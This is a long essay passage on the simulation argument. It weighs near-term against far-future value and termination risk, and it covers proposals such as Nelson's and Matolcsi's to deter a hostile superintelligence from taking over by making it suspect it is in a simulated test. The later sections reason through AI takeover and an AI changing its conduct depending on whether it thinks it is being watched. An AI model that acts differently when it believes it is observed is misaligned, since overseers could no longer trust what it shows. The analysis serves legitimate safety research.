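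A longtermist can avoid the doomsday argument by adopting SIA, but SIA limits the value of the far future if we may be simulated. Adopting SSA avoids that limit but leaves the doomsday argument in place, so choosing between the two anthropic rules isn't enough to avoid both arguments.

Splitting one's confidence between views doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that there are no simulations. If they split their confidence between SSA and SIA, and average the probabilities of being unsimulated, the far future leads by about 5 × 10³⁰. If they instead split it between counting only their own effects and counting those of all their copies, and average the values, the far future leads by only about two billion. There is no agreed way to choose between these averages.

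Tomasik's answer also depends on how closely the copies are linked. By a copy, he means something whose decisions mirror one's own, even if its surroundings differ. But historians who wanted to know how events might have gone differently would simulate people who make different choices. Tomasik considers a case in which all the simulated people differ from one another, and gets the same ratio as before if *F* is fixed. If *F* is uncertain and the choices aren't linked, the act-as-if reply works again for anyone who uses SSA.

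### Which simulations would count?

Some simulations might last as long as a real civilisation, so people inside them would have a far future to shape. Tomasik imagines a civilisation that runs two simulations, each a fifth as long as its own history. If the period before settling space makes up only 10⁻²⁰ of the experience in each, *F* is about 10⁻²⁰, and shaping the far future beats helping soon by a factor of 10²¹.

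He expects most simulations to be short, just as most companies and computer processes are short-lived. But his argument holds even if long simulations use more computing power than short ones. Suppose a civilisation puts half its resources into long simulations and a millionth into short ones. The long ones can contain at most half as much experience as the civilisation does, so they raise the value of far-future work by no more than 50%. The short ones still multiply the value of near-term work by 10²⁴. The objection succeeds only if civilisations run almost no short simulations. Even a civilisation that had unlimited computing power and ran every history in full would create people who might run short simulations of their own.

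A simulation might contain only a few people, such as those in one office. A donation to a distant country would then help nobody, because nobody would be there. Tomasik leaves such simulations out of *F*. Neither malaria nets nor far-future work does any good in them, so they don't affect the comparison between the two. They do give some reason to help the people one can see, and Tomasik suggests this may be the first good justification for giving slightly more weight to those nearby.

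Tomasik guesses that most highly accurate simulations would include everyone alive at the time. Simulators who want copies of just one particular person are probably rare, and realistic friends and colleagues may be hard to fake without simulating them too. If single-person simulations were common, the case for helping soon could be much stronger, because the computing power for one simulation of everybody could run billions of them.

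Simulated people might also not be conscious, in which case helping them does no good. Tomasik replies that most of the experience in a vast future would probably be digital too, so the same doubt applies to the far future. If there is only a 10% chance that digital minds are conscious, the expected value of near-term help in simulations falls to a tenth and that of the far future falls by nearly as much, so their ratio hardly changes. The ratio would change if digital minds can be conscious but simulators study history with cruder models that aren't, since that would lower *F* and leave *N* as it is.

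Some people also doubt that exact repetition adds much value, and think a thousand identical copies of a happy life are worth little more than one. On this view, near-term help across 10²⁴ identical simulations counts roughly once, and the far future regains most of its lead. In the revised text on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, Tomasik adds that far-future minds may be duplicates too, which would lower their value in the same way, although some civilisations might take care to make each mind different. He rejects the view because every possible experience already happens somewhere in an infinite universe, so it would imply that nothing we do for anyone matters. He also expects most simulations to differ in small details, but someone who discounts exact copies may discount near-copies as well.

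Near-term help could also have side effects outside the simulation. If a simulation with fewer insects needs less computing power, simulators might use the spare power to run more simulations containing insects. Tomasik finds this worrying, but thinks the effect could be small. If 99% of the computing power goes on soil, oceans and other lifeless things, halving the amount of life reduces the power needed by only 0.5%. Other near-term help, such as more humane slaughter, would barely change the power needed.

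### Would anyone run that many simulations?

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave a simpler version of Tomasik's limit in the podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021). If a future civilisation spends 0.1% of its resources on simulating worlds like ours, the future can be worth at most 1,000 times the present. This limit is 1/*F*, before any adjustment for intensity or for how hard the future is to influence.

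In later forum discussions of Tomasik's essay, some readers argued that *F* should be far smaller than one in a million. If the future is 10³⁰ times as large as the present century, its inhabitants have little reason to spend a millionth of it on one brief period of their past. A more natural guess might be that *F* is about as small as *E*/*N*. There would then be about one simulated planet for each real one, and the far future would lead by about 5 × 10³⁰. Another reader noted that most simulated characters today are in video games, which look nothing like our history, and doubted that we can say anything useful about *F*.

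Cotra answers that it is hard to be confident enough that simulations are rare. For someone who previously expected 10⁴⁰ future people, thinking it very unlikely that anybody would simulate us is not enough. They would need to put the chance at about one in 10⁴⁰ to keep the full value of that future. A chance of one in ten million would reduce the ratio between the value of shaping the far future and that of helping soon to ten million. There could be enough simulations to have this effect if just one person in a billion were as keen on the past as those who re-enact the American Civil War.

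This is persuasive about the average value of *F*, because a few enthusiasts can raise the average a great deal. If one civilisation in a trillion spends a millionth of its resources on such simulations, and the rest spend nothing, *F* is 10⁻¹⁸, which is still a trillion times larger than *E*/*N*. But a small chance that *F* is large can limit the value of the far future only for someone who decides for all their copies or uses SIA. A person who uses SSA and counts only their own effects can give simulations a one in ten million chance of being common and still value the far future almost as much as before.

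The readers' objection is also stronger if simulators want only a limited number of simulations. Tomasik's limit depends on *F* staying the same as the future grows, so that more computing power always means more simulated planets. But a historian may learn all they can from a billion simulations of our century and have no use for another. With a billion simulated planets per real one, and a future 10³⁰ times the size of the near term, the far future leads by a factor of 10²². If the number of simulations stays fixed, this lead grows in proportion to the size of the future.

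Tomasik recognises this possibility but replies that some civilisations might value ancestor simulations for their own sake and so keep spending a steady share of their resources on them. He doubts that *F* could be much below 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁰, since at least one person in today's population would probably want such simulations. Even if he is right, the far future leads by a factor of 10¹⁶ if *F* is 10⁻¹⁵ and 10²¹ if it is 10⁻²⁰, so the limit on its lead is too high to change what a longtermist does.

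### What would AI safety work lose?

Tomasik's *D* suits his own project of spreading an idea and hoping it survives for millions of years better than it suits preventing an AI catastrophe. He notes that people who want to prevent human extinction may not need to discount as much, because survival can't drift away from its purpose as an idea or an institution can. Without his hundredfold discount for later generations and changing AI values, *D* is one in ten, and the far future leads by a factor of a billion instead of ten million.

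If work on AI risk prevents a disaster in the next few decades, it also saves people alive now, whether or not we are simulated. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of spending the same sum. Malaria nets do one unit of near-term good. Work to prevent an AI disaster does a tenth of that, plus as much far-future good as a project aimed only at the far future.

| Far-future lead | Malaria nets | Preventing a near-term AI disaster | Far-future project only |
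|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 10 | 1 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

On Tomasik's figures, nothing changes, because both kinds of far-future work are worth millions of times as much as malaria nets. If the project that aims only at the far future is instead worth a tenth as much as malaria nets, preventing an AI disaster is still worth twice as much as that project. How preventing an AI disaster compares with malaria nets then depends mainly on how many people alive today it would save in expectation, and at what cost.

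Work whose only payoff is centuries away loses the most. As with the doomsday argument, this includes plans for a civilisation spread across the galaxy. It also includes funds that invest money to spend in a few hundred years, and some research on the values of AI systems. Suppose an AI would treat everyone now alive well, but would later fill other galaxies with things of no value. Correcting its values matters enormously in basement reality, but not at all in a simulation that ends within two centuries. An AI that would kill everybody this century is a disaster in either case.

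The near-term benefit of AI safety work may be less certain than that of malaria nets, though, because it depends on when simulations end. Tomasik quotes a suggestion that simulators would stop a simulation around when its inhabitants could run their own, to prevent runaway layers of simulations. Very capable AI might bring that moment close. In a simulation that stops there, a child saved by a malaria net today still gains some years of life, but preventing a disaster that AI would have caused a little later helps nobody. If only one simulation in a hundred continues past that point, the near-term part of the AI work in the table falls from a tenth to a thousandth. In the last row, its total value drops from 0.2 to about 0.1, nearly all of it from the far future in basement reality.

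## Should anyone try to please simulators or avoid being switched off?

In his comparison, Tomasik treats a simulation's end date as fixed. But anyone running our simulation could presumably stop it whenever they liked, and our actions might affect that decision. Termination risk is the risk that they switch it off. The philosopher Preston Greene notes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018) that Bostrom ranked it in 2002 as the third most probable cause of human extinction. Several writers have suggested ways to reduce it, some of which would change how people develop or regulate AI.

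### Being worth watching

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, argued that even a modest chance of being simulated should influence our decisions, because we should weigh every world we might be in by its probability. He assumed that we have ordinary human wishes, such as to live longer, avoid pain and be well thought of. He guessed what simulators want from the simulations people make today, and expected most simulations of the past to be for entertainment.

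He imagined someone in the future who wants to attend a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation might last one night and contain only the people in the building and a few others outside. A simulated guest who knew this would try to keep the visitor from getting bored or leaving. The guest would also have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation would end before they retired and would not include Ethiopia.

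Since nobody knows anything so specific, Hanson looked for advice that would be right on average across many possible simulations. His paper doesn't discuss AI, so the table's last column shows only one way a developer might apply each piece of advice.

| If simulators usually | Hanson's advice | What an AI developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop well before the end of history | Live more for today | Spend less on distant risks |
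| Leave out people far from the action, or fake them | Care less about the rest of the world | Worry less about harm to strangers |
| Prefer histories like their own, which made them rich | Make the world look likely to become rich | Keep building AI |
| Like pivotal events | Join in, and try to stop the event from ending | Work on AI, but draw the transition out |
| Like drama | Be entertaining | Take risks in public |
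| Reward good behaviour | Live a praiseworthy life | Put safety first |

To follow all of this advice, a developer would have to both press ahead and hold back, and amuse some simulators by being reckless while impressing others by being responsible. Hanson says only that each piece of advice holds "all else equal". To combine them, we would need to know how common each kind of simulator is, and he admits that future simulations will differ from today's in ways we can't anticipate.

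Living more for today has the firmest support, because it depends only on the premise that many simulations are short, whatever their purpose. But it is advice for living with the risk of termination, and following it doesn't reduce that risk.

Elon Musk, who runs an AI developer, has made a guess similar to Hanson's. According to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk on Kamath’s WTF Podcast*, he suggested that simulators would discard the less interesting simulations, leaving the most compelling ones. Hanson himself doubts that he is simulated. He told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that people today spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers, so he doesn't expect people in the future to be that interested in us.

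### Not running simulations of our own

Greene first warns that, if we are simulated, running our own ancestor simulations could overload the computers in basement reality. Programmers today usually end a program whose demand for computing never stops growing.

Simulators could instead change our physics so that our simulations failed, or change our minds so that we didn't want to run any. But Greene points out that such interference could ruin a simulation meant for research. Someone studying what caused the First World War would need many histories that followed the same laws and differed only in their starting conditions. Starting again might also be easier than repairing a history that had gone wrong.

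He illustrates the decision with an invented computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it too. She would love to see the results, but if she is already in one of these simulations, running the program will kill her.

Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it is worth 0 either way. If *b* is the probability that she is unsimulated, given that she runs it, the expected value of running it is

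*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1

The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so they will probably make the same choice. If she runs the program, then the original ran it a million times, so *b* is about one in a million and the expected value is close to −1. Under evidential decision theory, she should not run it.

Causal decision theory gives a less stable answer. On these values, she should run the program if she thinks it is less than 50% likely to kill her. But as she becomes more confident that she will run it, she should also become more confident that she is simulated and that running it would be fatal. If she becomes confident that she won't run it, running it starts to look safe again.

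Greene made the results unrealistically valuable to show that the problem doesn't depend on exaggerating the danger. If death is a thousand times as bad as the results are good, even a causal decision theorist should run the program only if its chance of killing her is below about 0.1%.

We know much less than Margaret does about what would happen, but Greene argues that scientists don't normally need certainty to reject an experiment. If physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a giant implosion, they would have needed an extreme benefit to justify using it. He tentatively concludes that we should believe we are unsimulated and still refrain from creating ancestor simulations.

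The first half of that conclusion depends on simulators reasoning as we do. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) objects that simulators might be aliens, and that some civilisations in a large universe will take the risk of running simulations. Greene's advice still holds, because if some simulators ignore the danger, we may be simulated even if we never run simulations ourselves, and refraining may still protect us.

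Greene considers the objection that all advanced technology adds to the resources needed to simulate us. He answers that a huge computer proving theorems, or even simulating billions of blissful people, needs a limited and predictable amount of power, while ancestor simulations can multiply without limit. His argument therefore gives AI developers a reason not to simulate whole societies of conscious people who could build simulations of their own, but no reason to train smaller models or build fewer data centres.

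A regulator could ban such simulations now and give up almost nothing, because nobody can make them yet. A later ban might mean giving up a lot. *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* (2015) argues that a civilisation like ours may need large, psychologically realistic simulations to avoid destroying itself. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* also discusses using simulations to test things without endangering the outside world.

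Suppose such simulations would lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, and that we think there is a 20% chance we are simulated. If termination is as bad as extinction, the ban does more good than harm only if there is more than a 5% chance that simulators would respond to our simulations by ending ours. Greene would add that running them should make us much more confident that we are simulated. If we were nearly certain, a chance just above 1% would justify the ban.

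### Not testing whether we are simulated

Greene's second warning is about a 2012 proposal by three physicists to look for patterns in high-energy cosmic rays that might appear if space were a grid inside a computer. Greene compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, the player has only weak evidence that it is empty, and if it does, the player dies and can't use the answer.

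No experiment could show that we are unsimulated, because a simulation could include any observation we might make. Greene therefore treats finding nothing as worth almost nothing, so the value of a test depends on what happens if it succeeds. In symbols, its expected value is roughly

*d* × (*K* − *s* × *C*)

where *d* is the chance of discovering that we are simulated, *K* is the value of knowing it, *s* is the chance that simulators would then stop the simulation, and *C* is the cost of being stopped. Greene doesn't put numbers on these. If being stopped is a million times as bad as the knowledge is good, the test is worth doing only if *s* is below one in a million. A low value of *d* makes the stakes smaller, but can't make a bad test worth doing.

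He thinks *s* could be well above that. If simulators wanted to learn how world wars affect political systems, their data would become unreliable once the people inside knew they were in a simulation and changed their behaviour. Philosophical arguments don't create this problem, since people in basement reality would come up with them too.

*Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog post, responds to Greene's account of the danger in the *New York Times*. It argues that simulators able to react the moment we discovered the truth must be watching closely, so they would have seen the warning in the newspaper and could fake the experimental results. They would also have run many other simulations that reached the same stage, and would probably have solved the problem by now.

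Bostrom agrees that simulators could fake the results, and he doubts that they would waste computing power simulating the whole observable universe on a uniform grid. He also agrees with Greene that we should probably not run a clear test even if one existed. He compares trying to "hack the simulation" to banging two rocks together in the hope of causing a nuclear explosion. It is foolish because it won't work, and it would be even more foolish if it could.

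The most detailed published reply, *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes* by the philosophers Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), recommends running any test that becomes available. They first question whether simulators care only about unsimulated worlds. Our simulators may be simulated themselves, and would then want to know what happens when people discover they are in a simulation. They might even end simulations whose inhabitants seemed unlikely to find out.

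This is more plausible if there are several layers of simulation. If basement reality runs ten simulations and each of those runs ten more, 100 of the 110 simulated worlds have simulators who are simulated. But simulators might usually prevent such layers to save computing power, in which case most simulated worlds would have simulators in basement reality.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also argue that the discovery would change little. We would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change, and many religious people already believe somebody made the world. Even if the discovery did change history, simulators might find the results useful, because people in basement reality could come to believe the same thing after a faulty experiment. Finally, they say that a rule of avoiding any possible disaster gives no guidance here, because simulators might stop a simulation for running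 the test or for not running it.

Together, these replies greatly weaken the case against testing. They don't weaken Greene's first warning in the same way, because nested simulations could exhaust the simulators' computers no matter how interesting our history was. Slate Star Codex takes this worry more seriously, but expects us to have superintelligent AI to advise us by the time we need to act on it.

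### Preparing for a shutdown after powerful AI

In *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk*, the astronomer Cirkovic (2015) observes that Bostrom's argument left out the AI that would make simulations possible, and the dangers that come with it. He argues that, in a range of plausible scenarios, including them lowers the chance that we are simulated. He concludes that we should give more priority to "traditional" existential risks, such as misuse of biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes.

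A civilisation may need very capable AI before it can run ancestor simulations, and that AI may destroy it first. This risk makes it less likely that we are simulated, but the effect is small unless AI destroys almost every civilisation. In the earlier example, where 1% of civilisations mature and 99% of people like us are simulated, AI that made maturity ten times rarer would lower that 99% to 91%. The fraction would fall to a half only if AI left one civilisation in 10,000 to mature. A hostile AI might also simulate its makers after replacing them, which would weaken the effect further.

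A lower chance of being simulated is a reason to worry less about termination and more about dangers inside our world. It less clearly favours work on volcanoes over work on AI, since the argument depends on AI being dangerous. Cirkovic's argument may barely change the budget of a regulator who spends nothing on termination risk.

Turchin and colleagues reach a more alarming conclusion by asking why anyone would run simulations. They guess that a future AI might need only a few to learn what humans value, and between ten and several thousand to test a new AI in a sealed virtual world. It might run trillions if it wanted both to study how AIs arise and to make hostile AIs elsewhere suspect they were simulated. Other simulators might simulate us for entertainment, or to learn why civilisations fail and leave no visible trace in the sky.

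They expect most of these simulations to end within tens or hundreds of years. If simulators want to know what kind of AI we create, they would miss the most interesting results by stopping before it appears. Once it appears, the AI may start running simulations of its own, and continuing our simulation could require enormously more computing power. Turchin and colleagues rank termination from this overload as the most likely, followed by termination soon after powerful AI arrives.

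The exception is a simulation run to bring back the dead, since its inhabitants would move on to an afterlife. Turchin and colleagues propose that humanity should allow simulations of past minds only if those minds survive when the simulation ends. They hope that our own simulators, if we have any, follow the same rule.

Depending on why simulations end, a developer or regulator would do different things:

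- If computing costs are the problem, they could cap computing, or design AI that won't run rich simulations.
- If simulators stop once they have seen powerful AI, a cap helps only by delaying it.
- If simulators keep benevolent AI and switch off hostile AI, as Turchin and colleagues suggest some might, developers should make AI safe, which they already have reason to do.
- If simulators stop out of boredom or by accident, there may be nothing useful to do.

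Slate Star Codex's plan to leave the problem to superintelligent AI also looks riskier here, because the AI's arrival may end the simulation. The plan could still work if the danger comes only from simulations that the AI later decides to run, because the AI would have time to consider the risk before running them.

### Does ignorance cancel out?

Many people respond to all these proposals by saying that we can't know what simulators want. The comments under the Slate Star Codex post show how easily the advice can be reversed. One commenter asks whether the simulation might be a test, with a huge reward for people who work out that they are in one. Another imagines a graduate student who runs hundreds of thousands of simulations and doesn't look at any of them until they have all finished, in which case nobody would notice anything we do until our simulation was over.

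The same problem affects plans to slow AI down. Suppose powerful AI will arrive in ten years, or in twenty if regulators delay it. The table compares two kinds of simulators.

| What the simulators do | Years left without the delay | Years left with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Study how powerful AI arises, and stop when it does | 10 | 20 |
| Give up on slow histories after 15 years, but watch faster ones for 15 years after AI arrives | 25 | 15 |

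The delay adds ten years in the first case and removes ten in the second. If the two kinds of simulators are equally likely, the expected effect is zero. On average, the delay adds two years if the first kind has a 60% probability and removes two if it has a 40% probability.

These differences matter even if there is only a 1% chance that we are in either sort of simulation. A two-year difference then becomes an expected difference of about a week per person, but across eight billion people that adds up to 160 million years of life, as much as would be lost if four million people each died 40 years early. Nobody knows whether the effect is a gain or a loss.

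For some choices, the ways simulators might react cancel out. If a developer is deciding whether to name a model after a river or a mountain, any story in which simulators prefer rivers is matched by an equally good one in which they prefer mountains, so it is reasonable to treat the expected effect as zero.

Delaying AI is different, because the reasons on each side are specific and aren't symmetrical. One is about when a researcher has enough data, and the other is about how long a researcher will wait. An even split between them would be a guess, since we have no reason to think they are equally strong.

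Suppose the delay has an unrelated benefit worth one extra day of life for everyone. If the simulators' possible reactions cancelled out exactly, that day would be enough to decide in favour of the delay. But if someone thinks those reactions could add or remove a week, and can't say which is more likely, the extra day doesn't seem enough to decide. Philosophers call this cluelessness. It gives no reason to change the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan has no effect on simulators.

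### Are some motives likelier than others?

The best answer to this objection is that we can infer something about simulators' aims. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* suggests that simulators would be especially interested in pivotal periods, and we seem to live in one. If so, we should give more weight to simulators who care about how AI turns out than to those who, say, want to study the weather.

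But this doesn't settle whether to delay AI, because both kinds of simulators in the table are interested in it and differ in when they would stop watching. The effect of a delay depends on how patient they are, and we can infer very little about that from their interest in AI.

Saving computing power is a more useful motive to consider, because almost any simulators with limited computers would share it, whatever they were studying. At Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁷ operations a second for a brain, simulating eight billion people for ten more years would take about 2.5 × 10³⁵ operations. His planet-sized computer could do that in less than a millionth of a second. The extra computing needed for a longer wait for AI would therefore hardly matter to simulators with such a machine.

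What we do with our own computers could matter much more. If we built a planet-sized computer and used all of it for work that simulators couldn't fake, they would need the full capacity of a similar machine to keep up with us in real time. Today's computers are far less powerful than that. Turchin and colleagues put the whole Bitcoin network in 2019 at about 10²³ operations a second, which is roughly one part in 8,000 of what those eight billion brains would need. So a cap on today's data centres would barely reduce the computing such simulators need, while a limit on what a superintelligent AI may build or simulate might reduce it a lot.

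Even then, simulators could restrict our computing instead of ending everything, and Bostrom adds that ending a civilisation needn't mean ending the people in it. They could also return to a saved point and run the simulation again if something went wrong. A limit on nested simulations is therefore a reasonable precaution for the future, but regulators would have little to enforce now.

Bostrom advised in 2025 that, to a first approximation, we should do the same things whether or not we are simulated. He recommended brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals. He thinks Hanson's points may be sound as far as they go but are quite weak, and that other considerations balance or outweigh some of them. Being simulated may have many weak or subtle implications, and the chance that we aren't simulated weakens each of them further.

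This is consistent with his ranking termination so high in 2002, because a danger can be serious even when nobody knows how to reduce it. His main exception is superintelligent AI. He thinks simulations plausibly matter to what such an AI would choose to do and to how people should create it. His 2024 paper on creating such an AI is about what he calls the cosmic host, a group of powerful beings that might include simulators.

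## Could the simulation argument guide how a superintelligent AI is built or behaves?

An AI could wonder, as people do, whether its world is a simulation. If it suspected that simulators were testing how it treats people, it might treat people better, even if there was no test. On a mailing list and in blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Rolf Nelson proposed using this doubt to restrain a hostile AI. He joked that nobody had changed how they lived after reading Bostrom's simulation argument, and asked whether an AI would ignore it too.

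In Nelson's example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate a number to 400 decimal places is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do it. Years earlier, people publicly promised that if they managed to build a friendly AI instead, they would have it recreate the hostile one with the same beliefs and observations. They would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it set out to destroy humanity, and let it finish if it didn't. The hostile AI has read about this promise and can't tell whether it is the original or the copy.

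The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004, in which a villain called Dr Evil learns that he may be a duplicate in his enemies' hands. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil should let the threat deter him, but wasn't entirely comfortable with that.

Nelson also suggested an "open promise", so that people wouldn't have to find the best promise in advance. They would commit to asking a friendly AI, once one existed, which promise would have worked best, and to keeping that one if it took no more than about one part in 100,000 of humanity's resources. He thought of these promises as a last line of defence that would probably fail. A hostile AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation, have a fixed assumption that its world was real, or have goals that explicitly concerned only things outside any simulation.

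In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom briefly discussed anthropic capture, in which an AI changes its behaviour because it thinks it may be in a simulation. An AI with modest goals should be the most likely to be influenced this way, because it would gain little by taking everything and could lose the little it wants.

### What would sparing people cost an AI?

In 2024 David Matolcsi turned the idea into a more detailed plan. He imagines that humanity eventually builds a friendly superintelligence and settles much of the universe. Our descendants then simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI, in enough detail that an AI just clever enough to take over couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation.

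Whenever a hostile AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, our descendants watch what it does next. To pass the test, it must leave people alive and free, prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, and rewrite its own code so that it never harms the people on Earth. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten real planets to use as it likes, within some ethical limits, while one that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

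Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of a goal that has nothing to do with people. If it is in basement reality, sparing the Earth costs it one planet. If it is in a test, sparing the Earth gains it ten. With *p* as the probability that it is in a test, it should spare us if

*p* × 10 > (1 − *p*) × 1

This holds when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. In general, *p* must exceed the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the reward.

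| What the AI wants | Cost of sparing us in basement reality | Gain from sparing us in a test | Spares us if the chance of a test is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward signal (Nelson's figures) | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| Paperclips | 1 planet | 10 planets | 9% |
| Paperclips, and sparing us causes a year's delay | 3 galaxies | 10 planets | nearly 100% |
| The same, with a larger reward | 1 part in 100 million of the reachable universe | 1 part in 10 million | 9% |

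Nelson gave the AI a value of 1 for taking over and doing as it liked, 0.999 for taking over but leaving people reasonably free, and 0 if the simulators cut off its reward.

Matolcsi himself raised the problem in the third row. An AI could probably launch its first spacecraft sooner if it turned the whole Earth into a factory, and the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach. Ten planets would be far too little to make up for that. Matolcsi answers that the loss is at most about one part in 100 million of what the AI could reach, even allowing for rival aliens. He thinks so many people would want to save their friends and families that our descendants would offer ten times as much.

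An AI that cares only about its own survival should be easier to persuade, and Matolcsi would ask more of it. In his scheme, it is sure to survive the test if it hands power to a successor that shares human values. It has a 50% chance if it keeps power but spares people, and at most a 25% chance if it does neither. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of being in a test, handing over power is better than merely sparing people as long as the handover lowers its chance of surviving in basement reality by less than 12.5 percentage points.

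The basic plan saves only the Earth, though. The AI takes everything else, so nearly all the value in the long-term case for AI safety is still lost. A total utilitarian should even consider the plan a net loss, since humanity gives up at least ten planets in worlds where it succeeds to save one in a world where it fails. Matolcsi accepts this, and supports the plan because he doesn't want an AI to kill his friends and their children. He also warns that an AI in a hurry to seize power might kill many people first, because a few extra planets wouldn't be worth any added risk of losing control.

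### Who would run the tests, and could they pay?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had already disputed several versions of this hope. He argued that people today couldn't build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence, and that an AI wouldn't give up half the universe in return for less than half. Matolcsi agrees with both points, but his simulators are people in the far future with superintelligent help, and they ask for only one planet.

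Soares also expects a clever AI not to give in to threats. Nelson's promise looks like a threat, since people would create the copy and then switch it off if it disobeyed. An early critic of Nelson pointed out that a hostile AI would have a reason to make itself unable to understand such threats before it learned anything about the outside world. Matolcsi therefore presents his plan as an offer. An AI that fails the test still gets a computer to run on, so it is no worse off than if nobody had simulated it and has no reason to make itself unable to understand the offer.

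It is harder to say where the reward would come from. The simulators live in a possible history where humanity succeeded, and the AI they hope to influence is in one where humanity failed, so the plan amounts to a bargain between parties who can never meet. Let *q* be the chance that humanity ends up in control. If it does, our descendants run *N* tests and pay *R* planets to each AI that passes. For an AI that counts every test, sparing the Earth is worthwhile if

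*q* × *N* × *R* > 1 − *q*

So only the total reward, *N* × *R*, matters. Running more tests makes it more likely that the AI is in one, but if the budget is fixed, it also shrinks each reward, and the two effects cancel.

| Chance that humanity ends up in control | Planets our descendants must pay in total to save one Earth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| One in a million | 1 million |
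| One in 2⁷⁵ | 4 × 10²² |

This way of counting follows SIA. If only one of the two histories is real, an AI that used SSA, with a reference class of AIs in its own position, would put its chance of being in a test at *q* regardless of the number of tests. Splitting the budget across several tests would then weaken the offer, so our descendants should run a single test with a large prize. In their debate, Soares and Matolcsi mostly assumed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which both histories are real and this difference between SIA and SSA disappears.

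The last row of the table comes from Soares, who thinks *q* could be astronomically small. Someone can be 50% confident that humanity will succeed without believing that half of the histories branching off from today go well, because facts that nobody knows yet may already have settled the outcome. If we are going to fail, saving us might take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. The few survivors in those rare branches would then struggle to trade for a single star for everybody else, even if they offered all they had.

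Matolcsi and others replied that the branches don't have to start today. Small random events 50 years ago could have changed who was born. If one more talented researcher would improve humanity's chances by even one in ten billion, *q* must be far larger than one in 2⁷⁵. Soares agreed that going further back makes success easier, but said that the people who succeed are then less like us and have more failed worlds to rescue. He thought we would deserve as little credit for such a rescue as a child who says he would pull people out of burning buildings if he were as big as a fireman.

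This may be right about the credit, but it makes little difference to an AI deciding whether to spare the Earth. The AI only needs to know if somebody is likely to reward it, whether or not they resemble us.

Soares also doubted that the survivors could tell which AI to reward, since one might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answered that they could run the simulation, see which AI took over, and reward it with whatever it wanted. After a long exchange, Soares conceded the point and agreed that a hostile AI should be willing to accept such an offer if the simulations were convincing.

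They still disagreed about whether our descendants would want to pay. Soares guessed that a wise civilisation would find better uses for its planets. Wei Dai, a commenter, said that nothing we say now can bind people after such a transition, just as a child's vow to spend all his adult income on comic books doesn't bind the adult. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly promised to spend only a hundred-millionth of his adult money on toys would usually keep his word, and that the plan requires no more than that. Another commenter thought an AI would still accept the offer if it saw only a 50% chance of payment. Halving the chance only doubles the payments in the table, and unless *q* is tiny, a small minority who still cared could cover them.

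### Which simulators should the AI heed?

Even if some simulators would reward mercy, others might want something else. In an online debate about a similar plan, one participant pointed out that the Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could therefore leave a gap for us and lose almost none of the light. If it would lose everything by failing a test of mercy, it should leave the gap even if the chance that it was in such a test were only about one in two billion.

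A sceptic replied that the AI might just as easily be in a test of its willingness to kill its creators, or in a trial version of a video game. If rewards and punishments for mercy are equally likely and equally large, the AI has no reason to give up even that tiny fraction of the sunlight.

The debate ended without agreement, but the argument that an AI should spare humans in case simulators reward mercy looks stronger. Most other tests that simulators might run wouldn't cancel that reward. Simulators testing how well an AI designs solar panels, for example, would hardly care about the small difference that sparing humans makes to its work. Only simulators who specifically wanted humans dead, or who severely punished any distraction, would give the AI a reason not to spare us.

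The AI would also have some evidence about who might be simulating it. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of people on Earth are obvious candidates to simulate Earth at the moment AI takes over, and that those who share human values have at least as much reason to do so as a hostile AI. He wrote his proposal partly so that a future AI would read it and learn that some people really intend to give what they promise. By contrast, he has no clear guess about what simulators would want from *us*, and tentatively concludes that the chance of being simulated shouldn't really affect what people do. An AI might still discount his proposal as evidence, since frightened people may promise more than their safe descendants will want to give.

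A hostile AI that won could run its own tests, in which it rewarded its earlier self for ignoring people. If it was much more likely to win than we were, it could expect to run far more tests than we could. Matolcsi replies that the rewards would take up more of its resources than the computing.

Such rewards are also worthless to an AI that only wants as many paperclips as possible. The victorious AI would have used its planets for paperclips anyway, so its younger self gains nothing by earning those planets. An AI that wants to survive does gain, because each copy benefits when the older AI keeps it running. Matolcsi doesn't know whether such an AI would still hand over power, but expects it to spare people because that requires giving up so little.

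### Telling an AI that it is in a test

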